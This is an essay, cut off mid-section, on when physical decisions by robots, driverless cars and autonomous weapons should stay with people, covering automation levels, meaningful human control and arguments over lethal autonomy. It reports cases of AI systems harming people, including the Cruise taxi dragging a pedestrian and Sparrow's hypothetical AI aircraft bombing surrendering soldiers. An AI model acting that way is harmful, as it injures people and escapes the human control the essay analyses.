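# Human judgement and delegation to autonomous systems: when decisions in the physical world should stay with people

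## What it means to delegate a physical decision

Delegating a physical decision means letting a machine choose what to do in the world without a person approving the choice. People face the question of which choices to delegate with cars, factory robots, surgical systems and weapons. A cautious approach leaves the decision with a person unless someone has shown good reason to give it to the machine. Applying this approach takes care because what looks like one decision is often several.

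A security robot on night patrol is a convenient example. Kingson (2023), in *Robots are your new office security guard*, described machines five feet tall that roll through office buildings at three miles an hour, looking for anything from a broken fire alarm to suspicious activity. Suppose one of them turns a corner at two in the morning and finds a man in a storeroom. Before the encounter is over, somebody or something will have settled:

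- how to steer around the boxes on the floor
- whether the shape ahead is a person at all
- whether he is a burglar, a cleaner or an employee working late
- whether to speak to him
- whether to call a guard or the police
- whether to follow him if he walks away
- whether to stand in the doorway so that he cannot leave
- whether to use force on him

Whether such a robot "is autonomous" is too broad a question, because it may steer and tell people from coat stands by itself but leave everything from the phone call onwards to a guard at a screen. News reports tend to leave this unclear. Al Bayan's *روبوتات تطوّق لصوصاً* (2026) reports that robot dogs foiled a theft in the garage of an Atlanta apartment complex and helped police catch two suspects by watching and surrounding them. "Surrounding" could mean that a guard steered the dogs by remote control or that software chose where they should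 stand, which are very different delegations.

Physical AI is AI that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine such as a car, robot or weapon. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and describes 2026 as the year such systems moved from research demonstrations into commercial use. One machine usually combines several components. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* explains that one model may identify objects and plan, another may turn images and instructions into movements, and controllers, sensors and motors carry the movements out. One component can therefore decide that an object is a person, and a different one can decide to move towards that person.

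The supervisor is the person who approves, watches or can stop the machine's actions. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves the particular action. For example, the robot proposes to block the doorway and waits for the guard to agree. With a human on the loop, the robot blocks the doorway by itself while the guard watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, the robot acts and no person can intervene in time. A guard whose video arrives ten seconds late is out of the loop for anything the robot does in those ten seconds, even if the guard's job is to supervise it. The labels apply to each decision separately, so one robot can have a guard in the loop for using force, on the loop for following someone, and out of the loop for steering.

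### One act or a whole class

A guard who sees a man on screen and tells a robot to follow him has delegated one act. The robot controls how it follows him, but the guard has looked at this man, on this night, and judged that following him is right. A building manager who sets the robot to follow any unrecognised person after ten in the evening has delegated a class of acts in advance and will see none of the cases. All the human judgement has gone into describing that class and setting the operating conditions, meaning the places, times, weather and situations in which the robot may act.

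A class can be easy or hard to describe. In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was developing a control system for a remote manipulator arm. An operator had to record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt only once: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on and the arm repeated the steps; if it met less, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could then run the routine on a nut at any angle by pressing one button, and could take back control at once by pulling the control stick. A single force reading was enough to determine whether the nut was off, but no such reading distinguishes burglars from cleaners.

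Delegating a class of decisions also means delegating cases that nobody foresaw. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) reported that a food delivery robot wandered into a police operation in June 2026. Permission to make deliveries on ordinary streets does not specify what a robot should do when it encounters armed police.

In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene pointed out that delegation covers more decisions than most people suppose. A person controlling a walking robot does not choose the angle of each joint or the spot where each foot lands, but accepts that the machine will settle those things as long as it does not contradict a higher command. Greene also asked what it could mean to break a rule of human control, given that people build AI and so have in some sense delegated every decision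 it makes. His answer was that the rule concerns which decisions people knowingly hand over. A manager who never considered whether a robot might block doorways has not decided to let it do so, even if its software permits it.

Greene also pointed out that an employer who tells someone to sort out a problem does not add that murder is off limits, or that the solution must not use up all the company's money. "How do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" he asked. Delegating "deal with the intruder" relies on far more unspoken assumptions than delegating a footstep. A machine that is better at inferring these assumptions reduces the worry, but the person giving the order still has to know which ones it will follow.

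### The presumption of human decision

The presumption of human decision is the rule that a person decides unless someone has made the case for delegation, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to delegate. Like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, it determines who has to persuade whom and what happens if they fail. It is not a claim that people decide better than machines. Each of its best-known forerunners contains only part of the rule.

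The oldest is a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, by the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors. They asked which functions people should perform and which machines should. They sketched four possible systems, from full automation to human controllers with better displays, and compared the abilities of people and machines in what engineers now call the Fitts list.

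| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint signals | Responding quickly |
| Recognising patterns | Applying force smoothly |
| Improvising | Repeating routine work |
| Storing knowledge for years and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Reasoning from cases to a principle | Reasoning from rules to a conclusion |
| Exercising judgement | Doing several things at once |

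Some of the report's entries were based on measurements. For example, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they were shown their instruments. According to the report, other entries were little better than informed opinion, and nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

The warning was sound. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) presented the list's statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. Respondents judged that machines now surpass people in detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured beliefs rather than machine performance, but Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* also calls the list "obviously out of date" and notes that specialists have not agreed on a replacement. *Why the Fitts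 list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* attributes the list's survival partly to its simplicity and generality. Its approach of asking whether a person or a machine performs each function better has outlasted its specific entries.

That question does not inherently favour people. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor at watching automatic equipment, and recommended that machines generally monitor people rather than the reverse. Their method can help someone meet a burden of proof, but it gives no reason to place that burden on either side.

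A second forerunner replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described ten levels of automation. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces and which comes to this:

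1. The person does everything unaided.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
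10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, human control depends on whether the person learns of the action soon enough to stop it.

*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan intended the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. He never meant them as design guidance, and he later remarked that readers had taken them more seriously than expected. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects to using a single scale because it makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. It proposes two separate scales so that designers can aim for high levels of both. Brooks's arm supports this objection, since it removed the nut unaided while the operator could stop it with one pull. The single scale also rates a whole task with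 one number, whereas later work rates the task's functions separately. Like the Fitts list, the scale describes choices but does not establish which should be the default.

The 2017 Asilomar principles come closer to a norm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, coordinated the 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar in California, and the signatories include 1,200 AI and robotics researchers. The sixteenth principle, on human control, reads "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that people have chosen (Future of Life Institute, *Asilomar AI Principles*, 2017). This leaves the choice to people but doesn't require them to give reasons, so a firm would comply even if it thought for only five minutes before delegating every decision in its storeroom to a patrol robot.

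John Havens, who then directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that people need to be in the loop until systems can show that leaving them out is beneficial more often than not. This puts the burden of proof on the machine, but the standard is low for dangerous work, since a machine could meet it while doing harm in four cases out of ten. GovStack's *Principles for AI Implementations*, a current statement for public digital services, calls autonomy "delegated, not absolute" and requires a fixed point for human review in every critical process.

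Under this presumption, anyone who wants to delegate a decision must name it, state the operating conditions and produce evidence that the machine will decide acceptably within them. A person keeps the decision if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, or if nobody considered whether to delegate it. Engineers therefore have to give the machine something harmless to do when it reaches a decision nobody assigned to it, until a handover, in which a person takes control while the task is under way. Standing still is the usual choice, but it is not always harmless, since a robot that stops in a doorway blocks it.

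The presumption leaves open how strong the evidence must be, and whether the machine has to beat an average guard, a good one or the tired one actually on shift. It also leaves open who may consent on behalf of the man in the storeroom, who signed nothing, and whether some decisions should stay with people whatever the evidence. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Conn that he would not demand meaningful human control in everything. Meaningful human control is control by people who understand the system, can influence what it does and can fairly be held responsible for it. Lin thinks the amount of control should depend on the decision, but he added that responsibility may become unclear without meaningful human control.

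The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised a harder objection in the same article. He argued that people have already given up control of power grids and traffic lights because the processes are too fast or too complex for anyone to follow. Where he is right, keeping the decision with a person means slowing the process down or doing without it, and that is a reason to delegate.

### Why physical action is a special case

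Software that ranks job applicants raises many of the same questions, but a physical system "turns decisions into changes in the world" (*Physical AI*, 2026). A manager can read a ranking before acting on it, whereas a robot's error, as Stanford Law School observes, can become motion before anyone can examine it.

The pilots' delay of 1.55 seconds roughly indicates how far a machine can travel before its supervisor begins to move a control, although disoriented pilots are a special group. In that time, the office robot covers about two metres at three miles an hour, and a car covers about 21 metres at thirty miles an hour. A guard can plausibly stay on the loop while a slow robot approaches a stranger. For a car's emergency braking, people have to make most of the decisions beforehand, when they describe the class of acts and set its limits.

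Besides time, a supervisor needs information, training and the authority to intervene, according to Stanford Law School. A supervisor who cannot intervene in practice offers little protection. Even one who can is prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence. For example, a guard whose screen shows no alarm may dismiss the sound of breaking glass.

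Some physical errors also cannot be undone. The World Economic Forum's *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* (2026) overstates this by treating errors in physical space as no longer reversible at all. One of its own examples is a factory robot that drops a part and halts the line, which can be restarted. An injury can't be undone that way. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human-driven car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, but its detection system missed the woman trapped underneath. The taxi then pulled over to the kerb on its own and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers. Almost anyone would have approved in advance a general rule of pulling over after a collision.

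*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) favours real-time monitoring and containment over review after the event, partly because of failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring helps only if it is fast enough. Containment, such as a low top speed, a fence or a weak motor, limits the harm from an error that nobody notices. *The Authority Resolution Framework* cites similar guidance from a public authority, which says that AI that controls devices should have only the permissions it needs and should require human approval before it acts.

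An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons combine both difficulties, because they may act faster than a supervisor can respond and nobody can reverse a death. International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how, so anyone who delegates the decision to attack must comply with those limits as well as meet a burden of proof.

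## Why delegation has to be justified

A rule that places the burden of proof on one side needs a reason for doing so. Most of the reasons come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, applied the rule to these weapons in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, arguing that whoever wants to deploy one must show that a specific use is acceptable in particular circumstances.

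Supporters of the rule appeal to responsibility, dignity, judgement and the way errors spread. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates objections that depend on the limits of technology from ethical objections that hold however capable the technology becomes. Better technology could overcome the objection that machines mistake farmers for fighters, but not the objection that no machine should choose whom to kill.

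### Who answers for the harm

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom to put on trial after an imagined atrocity. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has full knowledge of the situation and a reason for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. In outline, Sparrow argued:

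1. A just war requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less its programmers and commanders control what it does, and the less fair it is to blame them.
3. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
4. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow defended the first premise on grounds of respect and of consequences. He argued that when an army holds nobody responsible for a killing, it treats its enemy like vermin, leaves the victim's relatives without an explanation, and makes prosecution for war crimes impossible.

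On the second premise, Sparrow pointed out that programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices they never foresaw, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Armies prefer to blame the commanding officer, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepted this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, selects its own targets. He thought child soldiers were a closer comparison, because they make enough of their own decisions that the adults who send them do not control them, yet they are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

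On the third premise, Sparrow allowed that a machine might one day suffer in a way that moved people as human suffering does. The machine would then be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of building it.

The simplest reply is that somebody switched the weapon on. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes today's weapons as tools, no matter how much they do after activation, and suggests that the operator who chose to use one is a better candidate for blame than the tool. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A related complaint, in Galliott and Forge, is that writers on the responsibility gap often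 stretch the conditions for responsibility too far.

Heyns suggested that armies could name the person responsible for a weapon before each use, record what the weapon does and review the footage after every lethal use. He also saw a difficulty in holding commanders legally responsible. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if she knew or should have known about it and failed to act, and she may not understand a weapon's programming well enough to be held to that standard.

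These replies work for weapons that resemble long-range artillery, as Sparrow conceded the weapons of 2007 did. They work only partly for a weapon whose actions surprise its owners. An officer who releases a weapon she cannot predict is answerable for releasing it, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is answerable for letting it off the lead. But if the weapon then kills prisoners, she did not decide to kill them, and accepting the blame in advance does not make her deserve it. She is therefore responsible for the delegation rather than the killing. This is a good reason to insist that a named person delegate knowingly and on evidence, as the presumption requires.

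### Blame without control

Naming a responsible person risks treating that person unfairly. Sparrow concluded that autonomous weapons are unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame for acts outside her control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the officer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputations of the machine and its maker.

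Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, described how easily an army could seat a poorly trained person at a screen that streams a list of targets and require a button press to authorise each attack. Without the time or information to deliberate, that person "may be no better than an automaton". People usually excuse bad decisions made under such pressure, at least in part. Asaro concluded that it is irresponsible to design a system that creates this pressure.

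The same thing could happen to a guard who supervises a patrol robot. Suppose the robot asks permission to block a doorway forty times a night, and each time the guard has three seconds to decide from a blurred picture. The log will record forty human decisions, and after an injury the robot's owner could cite it as proof that a person was in control.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to tell real control from nominal control. The campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, but it had no detailed theory behind it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, summarises their two conditions:

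- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and intentions.
- **Tracing:** at least one person can exert control over the system and bears moral responsibility for its actions.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces both conditions to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of responsibility. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons for and against acting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in effect extended the mechanism to include a machine.

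Neither condition requires anyone to be operating the machine at the time. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, for example, failed the tracking condition. People want a car to pull over after a collision because that makes everyone safer, but that reason doesn't apply when somebody is trapped underneath. Whether the taxi met the tracing condition depends on whether someone at the company understood when the manoeuvre would be dangerous, had the power to change it and accepted responsibility for it.

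Calvert criticises one framework for autonomous weapons because it considers only the operator. Designers, regulators and commanders also exert control, from a greater distance and often long before the machine acts. He also reports a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that the human in charge of a weapon should act as a fail-safe, attract accountability and exercise moral agency. A person in a moral crumple zone only attracts accountability.

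The two conditions are more useful for identifying sham control than for guiding engineers. Calvert acknowledges that the concept does not yet offer enough explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. The building manager wants the robot to hold a stranger until the guard arrives, but the stranger, who may be a cleaner, wants to go home.

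### Being killed by a process

Heyns thought that letting a weapon decide whom to kill might still be wrong even if it met both conditions and was shown to save lives on average. The argument from dignity starts from the premise that nobody may take a life without considering that life and judging that there is enough reason to end it. A machine cannot do this, because it does not understand what a life is or what its loss means. A death is therefore arbitrary if a machine made the decision to kill, even if a soldier would have fired at the same person.

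Asaro compared this to the right to due process, which he understood as the right to question a rule and its application before someone who can understand the objection. He would reject replacing that person with an automated system, however well it performed. Kahn (2022) calls this position "Prohibitionism". Heyns emphasised the person who decides, arguing that someone has to take responsibility for each death and that machines "lack morality and mortality".

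The objection that a machine does not understand what a life is could also be made against a bomb, and a crew firing at a map reference very often does not know who is there. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) returned to autonomous weapons with an objection based on respect for enemy combatants. A response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed contrast with accepted weapons illusory.

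A defender of the dignity argument can answer that a person chooses a bomb's target. This distinguishes an autonomous weapon from an aimed bomb, but not from a landmine, which kills whoever steps on it. Heyns accepted this and gave the absence of a human decision as one reason to ban landmines. To be consistent, a defender must also condemn other killings in which nobody considered the victim, including some shelling that armies regard as lawful. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that shoots down missiles.

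A villager whose chance of being killed halves when machines select the targets could reasonably care more about that than about what the machines understand. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument has to hold that she should bear the extra risk. If the argument succeeds despite this, it supports more than a presumption against delegating the decision to kill, because it rules out delegation however well the machines perform.

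### Rules that need judgement

The law of war also contains rules that are hard to turn into software. Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the anticipated military advantage. The two have no common unit of measurement, and a bridge that matters greatly on the morning of an offensive may matter little a week later. According to Heyns, legal interpretations of the rule rely on notions such as "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable commander would do.

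Telling civilians from fighters can be equally difficult. Under the ICRC guidance that Asaro examines, civilians lose their protection by taking part in hostilities only if their act is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side at the other's expense. Someone who shoots in self-defence against unlawful violence does not meet the last condition, so an observer has to interpret people's motives as well as their actions.

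Asaro argues that the law of war requires a person to weigh different kinds of things in context, and that this weighing partly determines what they are worth. In his view, a machine applying fixed rules cannot do this, so such decisions should stay with people. He contrasts the law of war with chess, which a computer could master because its rules need no interpretation.

The premise about fixed rules is out of date. Asaro was writing about software that engineers program in advance and that can learn very little, if at all, whereas Liu and Xu describe current autonomous systems that derive their decisions from data through deep learning. Human judgement is also fallible, and Heyns acknowledged that people launch attacks based on a flawed understanding of the situation. Some uses also need little judgement at the moment of firing. If a weapon only returns fire and is used on a traditional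 battlefield, a commander could assess proportionality before sending it.

The remaining problem is one of evidence. An engineer can test a weapon's aim by counting hits, but testing its judgements of proportionality requires agreed answers, and reasonable commanders may disagree about them. Liu and Xu add that the reasoning of learned systems is often opaque, so an examiner cannot easily check how a machine reached its answer. The burden of proof for delegating such a decision is therefore hard to meet, even if the machine is good at making it.

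### One fault in many machines

Human errors differ from person to person. If a thousand guards each misjudge one stranger in a thousand, their mistakes will be scattered over many buildings and nights. A thousand robots running the same software may have the same average error rate but make their mistakes together, so the average doesn't show how many could happen at once. For example, if the robots all treat reflective jackets as a sign of an intruder and a cleaning company issues those jackets to its staff, robots in many buildings could misjudge the cleaners on the same day.

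Heyns warned that attackers could hack or deceive autonomous systems, and that these systems can be "brittle", so that even an unlikely error can be catastrophic. Machines can also make one another's errors worse. Asaro cited the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones average. He feared that autonomous weapons could similarly escalate a conflict before any political leader had decided to fight.

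Delegation can also be hard to withdraw. Sparrow expected armies to drop human approval in stages, because approval takes time, the communications link it needs is an easy target, and once one country has weapons that work without approval, others will have a powerful incentive to follow. If faults can appear everywhere at once and withdrawal is difficult, people should demand evidence before they delegate.

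Shared software spreads corrections as well as faults. A manufacturer that finds the problem with reflective jackets can repair every robot overnight, while retraining a thousand guards takes months and some will forget. Withdrawal is also possible. Asaro, who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, noted that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions made those weapons less profitable to produce and harder to use without repercussions, although armies already had them. The argument about shared faults and difficult withdrawal therefore justifies gradual introduction and a tested means of repair more clearly than it justifies keeping machines out. It also shows why good average performance is not enough evidence on its own.

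### The case for delegating

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could obey the law of war better than people do. He proposed an "ethical governor", which Asaro describes as a program that translates the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints. The governor checks each action the weapon is about to take against these constraints and blocks any that violates them.

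Arkin's case depends as much on the failings of soldiers as on the abilities of machines. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot immediately to survive. A robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first, because losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. Heyns recognised that machines do not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and do not rape. Machines can also record what they do, whereas soldiers may protect each other. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. Heyns also considered whether armies might have a duty to use machines that comply better with the law, as some human rights groups have argued for precision bombs.

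Delay is a second reason. The US Navy's Phalanx gun detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles automatically, and a crew that had to approve each shot might approve it too late. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers, then each year that regulators wait for better evidence, people suffer injuries that the cars would have prevented. Keeping a decision with a person can therefore also harm people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a machine.

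Asaro replied to Arkin that remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear, without handing the decision to a machine. He added that if software can distinguish civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, the soldier can use it for advice. Both replies hold where there is time to take advice, but neither helps a crew facing a missile. Heyns objected that when an army builds machines to meet the minimum standard of human conduct, it loses the soldiers who would have exceeded that standard by showing mercy. He also warned that if machines make war easier to start, total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

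Arkin's claim is about what machines could do. It becomes a reason to delegate when someone shows that a particular weapon, in stated conditions, complies with the law better than the soldiers who would otherwise decide. The presumption requires that comparison and allows delegation if the weapon does better. The standard of proof should take the harm from delay into account, since a standard that nobody can meet would keep people deciding even where they do more harm. The longer the delay and the more lives lost because of it, the less certainty it makes sense to demand.

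### Killing and other physical harm

The public distinguishes between killing and other uses of force, though less sharply than the philosophers do. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries and quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal and three lethal, and each group ranged from decision support to full autonomy. The table gives the mean ratings for decision support and full autonomy in each group. The last column gives mean agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

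| Country | Analysing satellite images | Drones disrupting communications | Identifying air strike targets | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 5.22 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
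| Italy | 5.19 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Greater autonomy reduced support only slightly in the non-lethal cases. Mean support fell by at most 0.42 points from satellite analysis to drones, and in China it rose slightly. In the lethal cases it fell by between 0.32 and 0.78 points, and the fully autonomous weapon had the least support of the six uses in every country. Even so, its mean was below 4, the true midpoint of the scale (the paper gives it as 3.5), only in Britain.

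The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet in most countries the mean rating for a machine that does so was on the acceptable side of the scale. The wording may explain part of this, because the question described a defence system that destroys enemy "units", which some respondents may have pictured as vehicles. Jungherr and colleagues also found that principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for the six uses combined (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but was clearly associated with lower support for the autonomous weapon (−0.17). Believing that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of support for that weapon (0.74).

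The means may overstate acceptance, because people with stronger principled objections were more likely to leave all six uses unanswered. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

The dignity argument, like the public's unease, applies most clearly to killing. Asaro suggested that similar arguments might cover automated arrest, detention and eviction, because these also override human rights. The arguments are weaker in these cases, because a cleaner wrongly trapped in a storeroom by a robot can complain to a person the next day and be compensated.

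Sparrow's argument is also weaker outside war. His first premise concerns deaths in armed conflict, whereas a manufacturer can compensate an injured customer without anyone deserving punishment. The moral crumple zone still applies outside war, because a factory worker can take the blame for a robot's error whether it breaks a wrist or kills someone.

The argument from judgement applies wherever a rule requires someone to weigh different kinds of things against each other. Police must use the minimum force that the circumstances require, and in UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, Heyns pointed to a growing number of deaths and serious injuries from the misuse of supposedly "less lethal" weapons. A robot with a stun gun would therefore raise much of the same difficulty over proportionality as a robot with a rifle. The argument from shared errors applies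 to every kind of physical harm, including minor injuries such as ankles bruised by a fleet of delivery robots.

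## Dividing a task into decisions and grading them

The presumption of human decision applies to one decision at a time, so anyone who uses it needs a list of decisions. The earlier list for the man in the storeroom came from imagining the encounter, which is an easy way to miss something. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a more systematic method in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work of any system, whether people or machines do it, into four functions:

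1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
4. carrying it out

When a patrol robot blocks a door, its cameras and microphones first gather information, which software analyses to report that an unrecognised person is walking towards the exit. A person or a program then chooses to block the door, and motors carry out the choice. Designers can automate each of these four functions to a different degree, from not at all to completely. For example, the building's owner could automate everything except the choice and leave that to a guard.

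A single autonomy label for the whole robot hides these differences. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, classed one robot as fully autonomous because it performed every action by itself, even though people told it when to fetch food or clean. It would not have counted as fully autonomous if the classification had depended on who sets the goals. For hospital robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

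The four functions are more useful for listing decisions than for predicting what supervisors will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The functions also affect one another. If the software has already labelled the man an "intruder", it has made part of the guard's choice for her.

### Eight things to grade

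The most obvious factor in grading a decision is the worst harm it could plausibly cause. *MIL-STD-882E*, a US military safety standard, classes an accident as catastrophic if it could cause death or permanent total disability, critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work, and negligible if the harm would be less than that. It grades financial and environmental damage on similar scales. The more severe the harm, the stronger the case for keeping the decision with a person, because even a very low error rate may be too high, and a low error rate is hard to demonstrate. However, the standard was written for accidents and has no category for loss of liberty. Trapping a cleaner in a storeroom for an hour would count as negligible, so anyone grading decisions about people has to add loss of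 liberty to the scale.

The next criterion is whether anyone can undo the harm, and how quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes and defends software, treats this as the most important criterion because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". A robot that follows the wrong person can turn round, and its owner can correct the software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) similarly distinguishes drafting an email from sending one, and calls for stricter controls on sending. Physical actions often have a draft stage too. A robot can stop a few metres from a door and wait while a guard decides whether it should block the doorway.

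*Builder, Defender, Breaker* divides the time available for a decision by the time a person needs to make it. If a man will reach a door in five seconds and a guard needs twenty to assess the situation, the ratio is a quarter, and nobody can properly approve having a robot block the door. The owner must either let the robot act without approval or not have it block doors in such cases.

How often a decision arises affects both the risk of delegating it and the evidence available. Suppose a robot makes a certain decision ten times a night and gets it wrong once in 100,000 times. One robot will make a mistake about every 27 years, but a fleet of a thousand will make one every ten nights. *MIL-STD-882E* therefore defines likelihood separately for a single item and for a fleet. Frequent decisions also tire the person who approves them, which favours delegation. They produce a track record too.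 *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, classes an AI as "unproven" at any type of task that is new to it, however capable it is in general, and gives it more autonomy only on evidence gathered at lower levels. A robot can build up that evidence for steering within weeks, but may never do so for using force because the occasion so rarely arises.

The number of machines that would share an error matters separately from frequency. Identical robots can all misjudge the same cleaners on the same day, so delegating a decision to a thousand of them requires stronger evidence than delegating it to one.

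Delegation is easier in a predictable setting because tests are more likely to cover what the machine will meet. Corridors are fairly predictable, but the people in them are less so. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds the question of whether an adversary can manipulate what the machine perceives. A burglar has a reason to dress as a cleaner, so a security robot works in a less predictable setting than a floor-cleaning robot in the same building.

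Some decisions need a value judgement, such as how much privacy to give up for security. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks whose success is a matter of fact from tasks whose success is a matter of preference, and expect that a person will need to specify what matters for the second kind. These decisions are also hard to check. *HAIF* allows only its lowest tier of autonomy when nobody can readily verify the result, and restricts the use of AI further if an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences.

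A person can keep a decision only if the machine can reach that person. Engineers sometimes respond to unreliable links by giving the machine more autonomy. This makes sense for a rescue robot searching rubble, which can't help anyone if it stops when it loses contact. It makes less sense for a robot standing in a doorway, where losing contact with the guard is a reason to move aside.

### When the grades conflict

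Turning the eight grades into numbers and averaging them would be a poor way to decide what to delegate, because thousands of harmless turns in a corridor would outweigh one use of a stun gun. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses a similar method for conversations with AI assistants. It scores each conversation by how reversible, visible and consequential the task is, then averages the scores within each field of work. That is a reasonable way to describe how people use AI.

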